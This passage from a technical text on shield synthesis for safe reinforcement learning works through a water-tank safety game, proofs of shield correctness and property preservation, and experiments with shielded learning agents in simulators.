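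**First round.** "Open" keeps the level safe for one step from levels 1 to 4, and "close" does so from levels 2 to 6. Every free state at levels 1 to 6 remains, because both actions are available and at least one is safe. A hold state has only one available action, so the level may rise to 7 from (5, open, hold), must reach 7 from (6, open, hold), and may fall to 0 from (1, closed, hold). The round removes these three states and leaves 21.

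In the second round, a state could fail because it relied on one of the three states already removed. Every remaining hold state leads only to free states at safe levels, none of which has been removed. When the valve is open and free, "open" still works at levels 1 to 4, and "close" works at levels 5 and 6 because it leads to hold states at level 4 or above. When the valve is closed and free, "close" works at levels 2 to 6, and at level 1 "open" leads to (2, open, hold) or (3, open, hold), which both remain. The second round removes nothing, so the winning region W has 21 states.

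*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* finds the same region by working backward from the unsafe states. It repeatedly adds each state from which the environment can force the play into the set, whatever the agent does. For the tank, it starts with 8 states, adds the same three and stops at 11, which leaves the other 21 of the 32 states as the region. The two methods agree because finite safety games are determined, meaning that from every state one player or the other has a winning strategy. *AbsSynthe* (2014) relies on this fact and on the Knaster-Tarski theorem, which guarantees that this kind of iteration has a fixpoint because a larger starting set never produces a smaller result.

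### The permission table

The shield permits an action in a state of W if the action is available and all its successors lie in W. For the tank this gives the following table, in which a dash marks a safe state outside W.

| Level | Valve open, free | Valve open, hold | Valve closed, free | Valve closed, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open | open | – |
| 2 | open | open | open or close | close |
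| 3 | open or close | open | close | close |
| 4 | open or close | open | close | close |
| 5 | close | – | close | close |
| 6 | close | – | close | close |

Simple arithmetic confirms the thresholds. Opening or closing the valve commits it for two steps. Opening it can raise the level by up to 4, so from level 2 the level reaches at most 6, but from level 3 it can reach 7. Closing it can lower the level by up to 2, so from level 3 the level stays at 1 or above, but from level 2 it can fall to 0.

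The shield permits both actions in only three states: (3, open, free), (4, open, free) and (2, closed, free). In the other 18 states of W, it permits exactly one. When a post-shield for this tank has to replace an action, only one permitted action is left, so there is no choice of replacement. With more actions, there can be several safe replacements. Alshiekh and colleagues then let the shield use any fixed one of them, or the policy's next-best safe action if the policy supplies a ranking.

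We can also check the table as a finished shield by searching the shielded model forward from (3, open, free). The search reaches 18 of the 21 states in W. It misses (1, open, free), (2, open, free) and (1, open, hold) because no permitted action leads to them from the 18. All 18 are safe and have a permitted action, so AG safe and the non-blocking condition both hold.

### Why the algorithm finds exactly the right states

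In their paper on *GenSys*, a tool for computing controllers, Samuel, D'Souza and Komondoor (2021) prove the algorithm correct by first showing that, for each round i, Wᵢ contains exactly the states from which the shield can keep the play safe for at least i more steps. For i = 0 this is true by definition, since only the current state has to be safe. Suppose it is true for i. A safe state then belongs to Wᵢ₊₁ exactly when it has an action after which, whatever the environment does, the shield can keep the play safe for another i steps. This is equivalent to being able to keep the play safe for i + 1 steps from that state.

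Now suppose round k + 1 removes nothing, so that Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ. Then every state in Wₖ has an action that leads only to states in Wₖ. The shield can choose such an action at every step, so every state in Wₖ is winning. Conversely, if the shield can keep the play safe forever from some state, it can do so for k steps, so that state is in Wₖ. Therefore Wₖ is exactly the set of winning states.

The number of rounds depends on how far ahead the shield has to plan. The tank needs one round of removals because every fatal commitment ends one step later. Samuel and colleagues work with infinitely many states, where the algorithm may never stop. In one of their test games, five buckets stand in a circle. One player empties two adjacent buckets, and the opponent then distributes one new unit of water among all five. The program took 3 rounds to find that the first player can prevent an overflow forever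 with buckets of size 2, but 69 rounds to find that the first player cannot do so with buckets of size 1.99999999999999999999.

For a finite game stored as an explicit graph, the computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph. According to *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, the problem is EXPTIME-complete if the input is a compact set of formulas, as it is for a symbolic tool. It is harder in this form because formulas over a few dozen bits can describe a graph with billions of states.

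One shortcut from model checking also fails in games. Pre of a union of two sets is the union of their Pre sets, so a checker can split a large set into parts and treat each part separately. The game operation does not have this property. From (2, closed, free), the shield can force the level to 3 or 4 by opening the valve, but the environment decides which, so the shield cannot force either one. An algorithm that treated the two levels separately would miss this state.

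*Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same operation for games where an agent must reach a goal. The iteration starts with the goal states and adds the states from which the agent can force a step into the set, so it computes a least fixpoint, while the safety game needs a greatest one.

### Correctness and non-blocking

Alshiekh and colleagues' proofs cover shields for any safety specification, including those that depend on earlier behavior, such as how long a valve has been open. The proofs use a game built from two automata. One records whether the run has violated the specification, and the other records whether the environment has so far behaved as the environment model allows. Each game state consists of one state from each automaton, so it includes the shield's memory of the past.

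A pair counts as safe if the specification has not been violated or if the environment has already departed from its model. Under the second condition, the shield wins as soon as the environment does something the model rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model. Without this condition, the algorithm would also have to defend against events that the modeller has declared impossible, and might find no winning strategy.

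The correctness proof is by induction on the steps of a run. The initial state is in the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if the next state is also in the region. So as long as the environment conforms to its model, every state reached is in the region and therefore safe, and the specification is not violated. The proof depends only on the shield having permitted each action, not on why the policy chose it.

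Non-blocking follows from the definition of the winning region. Suppose that for some observation a winning state had no action leading to another winning state. The environment could then produce that observation and go on to win, so the state would not be winning, a contradiction. The shield therefore always has at least one action available if the run starts inside the region. The standard algorithm checks this condition while computing the region, and reports that no shield exists if an initial state is removed from it. For the tank, this would happen if (5, open, hold) were an initial state.

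### Minimal interference

A shield that permits only "close" whenever possible, and permits "open" only at low levels, might also keep the tank safe. But the shield from the winning region forbids an action only when necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing a second environment in which the forbidden action would be dangerous.

Suppose the shield forbids an action after some sequence of events. The environment must then be able to force a violation after that action, using only moves that the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues define a random process that picks each next state uniformly from those the model allows. This process conforms to the model and could have produced everything observed so far, so it could be the real environment. A violation of a safety property takes only finitely many steps, and each has positive probability in the random process. If the shield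 had permitted the action, a violation would therefore have had positive probability whatever the policy did afterwards.

In the small tank, after "open" in (3, closed, free), the random process raises the level by 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each, so the tank reaches (5, open, hold) with probability 1/2. The valve must then stay open, and the level rises to 7 and overflows, again with probability 1/2. Permitting "open" at level 3 thus carries a 1/4 probability of overflow within two steps, and no later choice can reduce it.

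Minimal interference is relative to the model: the shield would still forbid this action if the real inflow never exceeded 1 per step.

A correct shield sometimes has to interfere with a run that would have stayed safe, so "forbids only when it has to" cannot be defined as never interfering with such runs. For example, the tank shield interferes with the run in which the valve opens in (3, closed, free), the level rises by 2 to (5, open, hold) and then by 1 to (6, open, free), and the valve closes. This run stays within the safe levels only because the second rise is small. Cano Córdoba (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, gives an abstract game with the same feature and points out that an earlier definition, from a 2017 article on shield synthesis, would require the shield to allow such a run.

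Cano Córdoba compares shields by their interference sets rather than by single runs. A shield's interference set for a given agent contains the situations in which the agent might choose an action that the shield blocks. A correct shield is minimal if, for every agent, its interference set lies inside that of every other correct shield. He proves that the pre-shield computed from the winning region is the only minimal pre-shield. Minimal post-shields can differ only in the safe action they substitute.

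The thesis also shows why this result does not extend to liveness. For example, suppose the valve must open at least once. If a policy always closes the valve, a correct shield has to force the valve open at some step k. The shield would also interfere at step k with a policy that keeps the valve closed through step k and opens it one step later, even though that policy meets the requirement without help. A shield that waited longer would leave this policy alone but interfere with one that opens the valve even later. Every correct shield therefore interferes with some policy that needed no correction, so no minimal correct shield exists.

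### A shield that looks one step ahead

An engineer writing the tank's rules by hand might allow an action if the level is certain to be between 1 and 6 afterwards. The resulting shield also respects the hold rule. It permits "open" up to level 4 and "close" from level 2, in each case only if the action is available. Using W₀ in place of the winning region W gives exactly the same permissions.

The faulty shield permits 27 state-action pairs, while the correct one permits 24. The three extra pairs are "open" in (3, closed, free), "open" in (4, closed, free) and "close" in (2, open, free). In each case the next state will have a safe level, but it may be one of the three hold states that the first round removed.

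Like the drone's one-step rule in the previous section, this shield satisfies AG safe but fails the non-blocking condition. To trace this failure, the model checker starts with the blocked states, which have no permitted action, and repeatedly applies Pre. The table omits the eight blocked states at levels 0 and 7 because no permitted action leads to them.

| Round | Safe states that first appear |
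|---|---|
| 1 | (5, open, hold), (6, open, hold), (1, closed, hold) |
| 2 | (3, closed, free), (4, closed, free), (2, open, free) |
| 3 | (3, closed, hold), (4, closed, hold), (5, closed, hold), (5, closed, free), (1, open, free), (1, open, hold) |
| 4 | (3, open, free), (4, open, free), (5, open, free), (6, open, free), (6, closed, free), (6, closed, hold) |

The initial state (3, open, free) appears in round 4, so a blocked state is three steps away. Going back through the rounds gives the trace:

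1. From (3, open, free), "close" leads to (3, closed, hold) if the level does not fall.
2. From (3, closed, hold), "close" leads to (3, closed, free) if the level again does not fall.
3. From (3, closed, free), "open" leads to (5, open, hold) if the level rises by 2.

In (5, open, hold), the hold rule excludes "close" and the shield excludes "open" because the level could reach 7, so no action is left. This is the only three-step trace from the initial state to a blocked state, since a smaller rise or an earlier fall would have left the level below 5. If the computation continues, three more rounds add the remaining six safe states. So under the faulty shield, every safe state in the model has a run that leads to a blocked state.

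A physical valve is always in some setting, so an installed system would have some fallback for when no action is permitted. Suppose it keeps the current setting. Adding this fallback to the model removes the dead ends, but AG safe now fails. The checker extends the same trace by one step, from (5, open, hold) to (7, open, free), which is an overflow. The first version of the model did not include this step because the trace stopped at the dead end.

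The shield computed from the winning region W blocks the third step of the trace. Because (5, open, hold) is not in W, the shield does not permit "open" in (3, closed, free), and the policy has to keep the valve closed until the level has fallen to 2. The state (3, closed, free) remains in W because "close" is safe there. The faulty shield's error was in its permissions, and a test that checked only which levels were reached would have missed it.

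### What the proof covers

The two checks prove a property of the 32 encoded states, the transition relation and the permission table. Applying this result to a real tank takes a further argument. Suppose the labelling function rounds the level down to a whole number of litres, an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per step, and with the valve closed the tank loses between 0 and 1 litres per step. A tank labelled 3 holds at least 3 litres and less than 4. After one step with the valve open it holds at least 4 and less than 6, so its label is 4 or 5, as in the model. The other steps work the same way, so the model is conservative for this tank. The model checker does not check this argument. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per step, the proof is still valid for the model but no longer covers the tank.

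The proof also checks the specification only as encoded. Suppose the engineer writes the flag's rule incorrectly, so that the flag always stays on "free". The model then no longer contains the hold requirement. Every reachable safe state now has an action that is safe for one step, which is enough for a run to continue forever. The one-step shield therefore passes both AG safe and the non-blocking check, even though it lets the policy open the valve and close it at the next step.

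Another formula can expose the mistake if it refers to the valve and not to the flag. Alshiekh and colleagues write their three-second rule in this way. For the small tank, the part about opening would be

G((closed ∧ X open) → X X open),

where X means "at the next step". The model with the broken flag violates this formula with a run in which the valve is closed, then open, then closed. The correct model satisfies it.

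## Which proved properties hold for every policy behind the shield

Any property that holds for every run of the shielded model also holds for a learned policy that takes only permitted actions, even though the checks on the small tank did not involve such a policy. The model leaves the choice among permitted actions open, so it already includes all of the policy's runs. A property that only some of the model's runs have may fail for the policy, because the policy may never produce those runs.

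### From a real run to a run of the model

The pair (x, m) describes the complete system at one moment. The world state x includes the exact water level and the shield's memory. The policy's internal state m includes its network weights, memory and random number generator. The labelling function L maps x to the safety-relevant state L(x).

The argument needs two conditions:

1. The policy always takes an action a that the shield permits, so P(L(x), a) is true.
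2. Whenever action a can take the world from x to x′, the environment model allows it, so T(L(x), a, L(x′)) is true.

Under these conditions, every real step from x to x′ is also a step of the shielded model, because T_P(L(x), L(x′)) holds by definition. If the real system also starts in a state whose label is an initial state of the model, the labels along any real run form a run of the shielded model, which does not include the policy's internal state m.

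Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, used the same idea to verify programs too large to check directly. Every initial state and transition of the program must have a counterpart in their abstract model. They used this model to verify a processor circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

The second condition must hold for each action separately. Suppose the wind can push the drone into a building when it flies north, but the model lists this crash only under "east". The shielded model contains the crash as long as the shield permits both directions. If the shield forbids "east", the crash disappears from the model, but the real drone can still hit the building when it flies north.

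The model must include the environment's rare and hostile responses as well as its common ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid with two drones and models the second as trying to collide with the first. The guarantee then holds however the second drone behaves, even if it learns the first one's habits.

### Simulation and the preservation proof

Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, call this relationship between two models a simulation. A relation H between the states of M and the states of M′ is a simulation if, whenever H(s, s′) holds, s and s′ agree on the atomic propositions of M′ and every fair path from s has a matching fair path from s′, with H relating the two paths state by state. Without fairness constraints, matching single steps is enough, so if s can move to t, then s′ must be able to move to some t′ with H(t, t′).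 M′ simulates M if H also relates every initial state of M to an initial state of M′.

Here M is the real system with its policy, M′ is the shielded model, and H relates (x, m) to L(x).

If an LTL formula about the labels holds for the shielded model, it holds for every policy behind the shield. If a policy could produce a run that violates the formula, the labels of that run would form a violating run of the model.

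Universal CTL formulas use only the quantifier A once all negations stand directly in front of atomic propositions. Grumberg and Long's proof for these formulas uses induction on formula structure. Atomic propositions have the same value in related states, and the Boolean and temporal operators preserve the result. The main case is a formula Aψ, "every run from here satisfies ψ". Suppose Aψ holds in L(x), and take any real run from (x, m). Its labels form a run from L(x). That run satisfies ψ, so by the induction hypothesis the real run does too. This is true of every real run from (x, m), so Aψ holds in (x, m).

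The same argument fails for Eψ, which means that some run from the current state satisfies ψ. The shielded model may have such a run, but there may be no real run with the same labels. Grumberg and Long give AG EF p as an example of a formula outside their universal logic.

The induction does not depend on the number of states, so the real system can have infinitely many.

### Stochastic, changing and attacked policies

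A policy may choose its actions at random. Cano Córdoba defines the Markov chain formed by combining a stochastic policy with a Markov decision process, and the chain's traces contain only steps with positive probability. If the policy gives every forbidden action probability zero, each trace corresponds to a run of the shielded model, so AG safe holds on every trace, which is stronger than holding with high probability.

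A policy may also depend on its history. For example, it might open the valve on odd-numbered visits to (3, open, free) and close it on even-numbered visits. The shielded model has no visit counter, but it allows both actions at every visit, so it includes this alternating run.

The proof does not require the policy's weights to stay fixed, so it also covers training, which changes them between steps. Alshiekh and colleagues define correctness over all traces that the environment, the shield and the learner can produce together. But training usually runs in episodes, and each reset has to put the system into an initial state of the model. A reset to (5, open, hold) would put the tank outside the winning region. Very short episodes can also break liveness properties. If the trainer resets the tank to (3, open, free) after every step, an agent that opens the valve whenever the shield allows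 it never has to close it.

The proof also assumes that the shield's permissions stay fixed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions probabilistic shields that loosen their risk threshold as the agent becomes more proficient. A proof about the original permissions does not cover the looser ones. One way to cover both is to check a model that permits every action any version of the shield permits.

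The proof also holds when the policy is under attack. An attacker who adds noise to the policy's camera images or replaces its weights can make it choose the worst permitted action at every step, but the shielded model includes those runs. The proof does not cover an attacker who changes the shield's inputs or permissions, or changes an action after the shield has approved it. In the *Seaquest* experiment, noise on the screen would have affected the agent but not the shield, which read the simulator's internal state. If a policy and its shield share a camera, the same noise can cause errors in both.

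An engineer can therefore retrain the network or replace it with a much larger one without repeating the proof. One exception is a change in speed. If the model assumes the network chooses an action in one second but a larger network takes two, an open valve may add 4 units of water before the next action instead of the 2 the model allows. The second condition then fails, even though the shield and the tank are unchanged.

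### Post-shields and their replacement rules

With a pre-shield, the first condition depends on the code that applies the list of permitted actions. A post-shield enforces the condition directly, because it accepts any proposed action and always outputs a permitted one.

A theorem by Grumberg and Long about Moore machines applies to shielded policies. A Moore machine is a finite-state machine that has a next state for every possible input. The shield and the environment model together form one, with the policy's proposed action as the input. Grumberg and Long call the source of the inputs the "environment", but here it is the policy. They define a maximal source, which can supply any input at any step, and prove that the machine satisfies a universal formula with every source if and only if it satisfies the formula with the maximal source. They note that this also covers sources that no finite-state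 machine can describe.

Universal properties hold whether the shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule, at random or by the policy's own ranking, because the shielded model includes a run for each permitted replacement.

How the shield chooses a replacement action matters for learning. When the policy ranks several actions and none of them is safe, Alshiekh and colleagues' convergence argument requires the shield to choose the replacement from a probability distribution that does not change over time. Otherwise the shield and the environment do not form a single Markov decision process, and the standard convergence results do not apply.

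The shielded model describes the actions the system executes, so a proof of AG safe does not show how often the policy proposes a forbidden action.

### Eight properties and two policies

Two simple policies illustrate which proved properties hold for a policy behind the shield. Both act behind the correct tank shield and start in (3, open, free). When the shield permits both actions, the close-first policy closes the valve and the open-first policy opens it. In all other states, both policies take the only permitted action.

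| Property | Shielded model | Close-first policy | Open-first policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG(1 ≤ level ≤ 6) | true | true | true |
| G F closed | true | true | true |
| EG(level ≤ 3) | true | true | false |
| EF(level = 6) | true | false | true |
| AG EF(level = 6) | true | false | true |
| G F open | false | false | false |
| G F(level = 6) | false | false | false |
| AG(level ≤ 5) | false | true | false |

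The first two properties are universal and hold in the shielded model, so they must hold for both policies. The next three also hold in the model, but each fails for one of the policies.

EF(level = 6) is true in the model because the policy may open the valve twice, with the level rising by 1 and then by 2. The close-first policy instead lets the level fall to 1, where the shield permits only "open". Two steps with the valve open then bring the level to between 3 and 5, and the policy closes the valve again. It can therefore reach only 14 of the model's 18 reachable states, and none of those 14 has level 6.

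AG EF(level = 6) means that the tank can always be refilled to level 6. This is true in the shielded model, where some run from every reachable state gets there within five steps. But the close-first policy never refills the tank to that level. The proof shows that the shield and the environment model always allow recovery, but the policy can still fail to recover.

Clarke and colleagues accept the same limit for abstract models in general. They note that a property such as absence of deadlock requires a stronger proof of progress. One of them adds in a footnote that people should want the stronger proof anyway, because a system that will do something useful is better than one that might.

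An existential property can also fail to transfer because a conservative model may include environment responses that never occur. If the real inflow never raises the level by more than 1 per step, the open-first policy cannot reach level 6 either. It opens the valve until the level is 5, where the shield makes it close the valve.

### Possibilities that do hold for every policy

Some existential properties hold for every policy, but proving them takes a different computation. The checker must require a helpful response from the environment after every permitted action, so it computes the least fixpoint of

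Z = p ∨ ∀a. (P(s, a) → ∃s′. (T(s, a, s′) ∧ Z(s′))).

For p = (level = 6), the result contains only 4 of the 18 reachable states: the three with level 6, and (4, open, hold), where the only permitted action may raise the level by 2. For p = (level ≤ 2), it contains all 18. Under every policy, therefore, the level can still fall to 2, provided the environment really can make the responses in the model. The shield must also be non-blocking, because the condition after ∀a is vacuously true in a blocked state.

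Existential properties also transfer to a policy if it gives every permitted action a positive probability and the environment can make every modelled response. Each step of the shielded model is then possible in the real system, so the matching works in both directions. Clarke and colleagues state without proof a version of this result for what they call exact approximations.

Exploration during training can provide such a policy. Suppose the close-first policy picks a permitted action at random with probability 0.1 at each step, and each possible rise or fall in the level has probability 1/2. When both actions are permitted, the policy opens the valve with probability 0.05. From every reachable state, the tank then has at least a 1 in 640 chance of reaching level 6 within five steps, so with probability 1 it reaches that level infinitely often. If the engineer turns exploration off after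 training, a tank that starts in (3, open, free) never reaches level 6.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses exploration in a similar way. If a drone must eventually reach its destination, a shield may only need to keep it out of states from which it can no longer get there, such as being in flight with too little battery left. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually try the remaining actions.

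### Liveness on the tank

A proved property transfers to every policy behind the shield if it is universal, so liveness properties can transfer even though shields mostly enforce safety properties. The distinction between universal and existential properties is separate from the one between safety and liveness. *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022), a set of lecture slides, classifies AG p as universal safety, EG p as existential safety, AF p as universal liveness and EF p as existential liveness. For example, G F closed is a universal liveness property and transfers, while EG(level ≤ 3) is an existential safety property and does not.

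The property G F closed ("the valve is closed again and again") holds for every policy because an open valve always raises the level and the shield makes the policy close it at level 5 or 6. The longest sequence of open states starts when the valve opens at level 1 and passes through levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, so any five consecutive states include at least one with the valve closed. Without the shield, the property would fail because the tank could overflow and remain in the absorbing state (7, open, free) forever.

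If the checker proves, without fairness constraints, the liveness property that every run of a finite model visits p again and again, then there is a fixed limit on the wait between visits. A run that could avoid p for more steps than there are states would visit some state twice and could repeat that loop forever. The checker has therefore in effect proved a safety property with a deadline.

G F open, "the valve is open again and again", does not hold for every policy. A closed valve may leave the level unchanged, and at level 3 the shield permits only "close", so the tank can stay there forever. This could happen in a house where nobody uses any water. The property needs the assumption that a closed valve does not leave the level unchanged forever, which the engineer can write as one fairness constraint for each level k from 1 to 6:

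G F ¬(closed ∧ level = k).

If the valve stayed closed from some point on, the level would keep falling until it reached 1, where the shield permits only "open". So every run that satisfies the constraints also satisfies G F open, whichever policy is used. The constraints are assumptions about water use, which can satisfy them by itself however long the policy keeps the valve closed.

The list omits the constraint for k = 0 because including it would let a faulty shield pass the check. If the shield let the tank run dry, the valve could remain closed forever at level 0, and the constraint would exclude exactly those runs.

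The preservation proof holds under fairness constraints because Grumberg and Long's definition of simulation matches fair paths with fair paths. But the proved properties then carry over to the real system only if every real run satisfies the constraints. If the house stays empty forever, the proof of G F open is still valid for the model but doesn't apply to that tank.

No assumption about the water can make G F(level = 6) hold for every policy, because the close-first policy never reaches level 6 however the water rises and falls. The property would also need an assumption about the policy, and even the open-first policy does not guarantee it, because it never reaches level 6 if every rise is 1. Proving a liveness property that depends on the policy's choices requires either a shield that forces particular actions or a check of the policy itself.

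### When a property fails in the shielded model

The last row of the table shows that a property can fail in the shielded model and still hold for a particular policy. For AG(level ≤ 5), a model checker returns a run in which a policy opens the valve twice and the level rises from 3 to 4 to 6. The close-first policy closes the valve in the first step, so it never produces this counterexample.

In *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, Grumberg (2022) distinguishes weak from strong preservation. Under weak preservation, a formula that is true in the abstract model is also true in the original, but one that is false in the abstract model may be true or false in the original. Under strong preservation, a formula is true in the abstract model exactly when it is true in the original. The argument for shields gives only weak preservation, and only for universal properties.

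If a universal property fails on the shielded model, and the environment model contains no impossible responses, at least one policy behind the shield violates it. A policy that chooses at random among the permitted actions can produce every run that the shielded model allows, including a run that violates the property. No method could therefore prove the property for all policies behind that shield.

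An engineer who needs AG(level ≤ 5) can add the actual policy to the model or change the shield. If the engineer declares level 6 unsafe and recomputes the winning region, the new shield also forbids "open" in (4, open, free) and in (2, closed, free). The property then holds for every policy, but the policy has a choice in only one reachable state, (3, open, free).

### Reward, task success and expected cost

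Expected reward depends on how likely each run is, but the shielded model contains no probabilities. Cano Córdoba defines the expected return over the traces of the Markov chain that a policy induces, so two policies can have different returns with the same shield and environment.

The same safety proof covers both policies in the tank example, but their long-run average levels differ. Suppose again that each possible rise or fall has probability 1/2. The average level is then 2.75 with the close-first policy and about 3.89 with the open-first policy. The open-first policy costs about 41 per cent more if heating costs are proportional to the level, but it is the better policy if the reward is for keeping water in stock.

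Task success can differ just as much. If the task is to fill the tank to level 6, the open-first policy succeeds with probability 1 in this environment, and the close-first policy never succeeds.

The reward may also depend on details the model leaves out. In Alshiekh and colleagues' larger tank, the heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer does not know in advance. The agent has to learn this relationship, but the shield can enforce safety without it.

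A cost limit that holds on every run also holds for every policy behind the shield. In the small tank, after every visit to level 1, the level is at least 2 at the next step and at least 3 at the step after that, so the long-run average level cannot fall below 2. This gives a minimum heating cost for every policy. The level may stay at 6 forever if nobody uses water, so the model gives no upper limit below 6 for the average.

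## Experiments that compute shields and train policies behind them

Researchers have measured, mostly in simulators, how long a shield takes to compute, how much memory it needs and how well an agent learns behind it, since a proof that covers every policy does not establish these. If the environment model matches the simulator, a correct shield prevents every violation, so finding zero violations mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The computing times and rewards are more informative.

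### Faster learning on small problems

In their 2017 experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues computed each shield in 2 seconds or less on a desktop computer. In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Its shield took 2 seconds. The shield for a 15×9 grid with a second, moving agent took 0.6 seconds, the one for the simulated car took 2 seconds, and the one for the hot-water tank, whose game had 602 states, took less than a second. The paper does not say whether the synthesis program used BDDs.

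The grid robots used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future returns for each state and action. A robot submitted either a single action or a ranking of three to a post-shield, which checked them. After a rejection, the robot updated its estimates for both the rejected actions and the executed one, so a step in which all three ranked actions were rejected updated four estimates.

Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, but the feedback after a rejected action also affected the results. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized for rejected ones found the optimal path. Agents that submitted a single action, or were penalized for each rejection, settled on worse paths. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties for violations never reached the highest reward, although an unshielded agent without those penalties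 did.

The car used a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster. In the tank experiment, agents found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but sooner with it. The *Seaquest* shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing needlessly without rescued divers. This shield prevented all violations and left learning performance unchanged.

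For both grids, the synthesis program received an exact description of the simulator, so these experiments could not show the effect of model errors. The paper also does not state how many training runs each learning curve represents, so small differences between the curves are hard to interpret.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeats the comparison using a pre-shield and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes a neural policy in small steps. The agent steered a drone that had to deliver a package while a second drone, which the shield's model treated as hostile, flew in the same grid. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each collision, and a small penalty for each step.

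The shielded and unshielded agents ended with similar rewards, averaged over five runs. The unshielded agent learned to avoid the other drone by colliding with it, while the shielded agent never collided and needed a fraction of the training time. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of this task, and the shield handled it. In *Seaquest* the shield handled only oxygen and surfacing, and the agent still had to learn everything else, which may be why the shield did not help it learn.

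### The price of caution

In a second drone experiment, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone one cell off course at each step. The shields limited the risk of hitting a building within 20 steps, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Each threshold applies to a single action, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher.

The unshielded agent learned the shortest path, through a narrow gap between buildings. Behind the shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther away from them. Behind the shield with threshold 0, it flew all the way around and earned a lower final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations, but the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the agent with threshold 0.

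A threshold of 0 gives nearly the same absolute guarantee as the safety game. The shield then permits an action only if the agent can afterwards avoid the buildings with certainty for 20 steps. This is equivalent to stopping the winning-region computation after 20 rounds. If the computation has reached its fixpoint by then, as it probably has on a small map, the shield guarantees safety forever.

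Tempest, the synthesis tool that lists states explicitly, computed the shields in both drone experiments. Pranger and Könighofer have since written a library that connects it to Gymnasium, the usual Python interface between environments and learning algorithms. A user supplies a model, a safety property such as "minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold such as 0.05. The library stores the risk it computes for each action, so it can compare those risks with a new threshold without running the model checker again.

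Pranger and Könighofer also changed how Tempest calculates probabilities in games with several agents. The usual method refines its estimate of each probability step by step and can stop before the estimate is accurate. If it underestimates a risk, the shield can permit an action it should forbid. The new algorithms are sound, meaning they bound the error in each estimate.

Writing the model is still the hard part for most users. For MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid environments with random movement and additional agents, the software generates the shield's model from the environment's definition, which avoids mistakes in copying the map by hand. Because the model and the simulator therefore agree from the start, training in these environments provides little evidence of how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

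### Requirements that change while the robot moves

Every shield so far was computed for a fixed map. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that sees only a square region around itself and discovers obstacles as it moves. Each newly visible obstacle changes the set of safe states. Recomputing the shield from scratch at every step is slow. Computing one in advance for every arrangement of obstacles is impossible, because even the coarsest map in the experiments has 20 × 20 = 400 cells that may hold an obstacle, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

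Corsi and colleagues instead prepare one shield for each cell, as if that cell held the only obstacle. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program allows only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow. This never forbids a safe action, since an action that is unsafe with one obstacle is also unsafe with more.

However, the intersection may permit too much. Suppose a robot must leave a passage to the left or to the right, and there is an obstacle on each side. The shield for the left obstacle permits only "right" and the shield for the right obstacle permits only "left", so the robot has no permitted action. The program therefore runs the winning-region computation from the tank example on the permissions that remain. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result is the least restrictive shield for all the obstacles together.

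This computation starts from a model that already lacks many transitions, so it needs fewer rounds and each round has less to process. According to the paper, the program represents states, inputs and transitions as BDDs. BDDs suit the method because intersecting two shields takes one conjunction of diagrams, and the winning-region computation can start directly from the result.

The robot moves roughly like a car, with a position, a heading, five possible speeds and 17 turning rates, and small random disturbances shift it at every step. The program divides the positions and headings into a grid. For each cell, the model includes every cell the robot might reach from anywhere inside it, which makes the model conservative. On a personal computer, the coarsest grid took 2 minutes 12 seconds to build and 1 minute to process into shields. The finest took 9 minutes 35 seconds to build and 9 minutes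 25 seconds to process.

Corsi and colleagues then tested the shields on 70 random navigation tasks with a learned policy that had access to the whole map. The robot never collided. On average, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and recomputing it from scratch took up to five times as long. The difference was largest on the finest grid.

These times are still long for a moving robot, because one step of the model lasts 0.1 seconds. A simulator can pause until the new shield is ready, but a real robot would have to stand still or use a model with longer steps. One of the five speeds is zero, but in the model disturbances can move the robot even at that speed.

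Switching from one shield to the next can also be unsafe, because an obstacle may come into view too late to avoid. Each shield therefore treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, so the robot never commits to entering unseen territory. If the new shield has no safe action for the current state, the robot keeps using the old one, which remains valid as long as the obstacles do not move. Corsi and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the robot always has a safe action.

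In some simulations the robot had no useful action and got stuck, which violates neither AG safe nor the non-blocking condition. Corsi and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Assumptions that fail while the agent acts

A shield may also need to change because the environment does something its model excludes. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a form of specification that lists its assumptions explicitly. Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is the part of LTL that consists of formulas of the form

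(Iₑ ∧ G Rₑ ∧ G F Jₑ) → (Iₛ ∧ G Rₛ ∧ G F Jₛ).

The index e stands for the environment and s for the system that the shield controls. On each side, I is a condition on the initial state, R restricts every step, and J is one or more conditions that must each hold infinitely often. The formula requires the guarantees on the right whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions on the left. Synthesis from formulas of this form takes time polynomial in the number of game states, while synthesis from arbitrary LTL formulas can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

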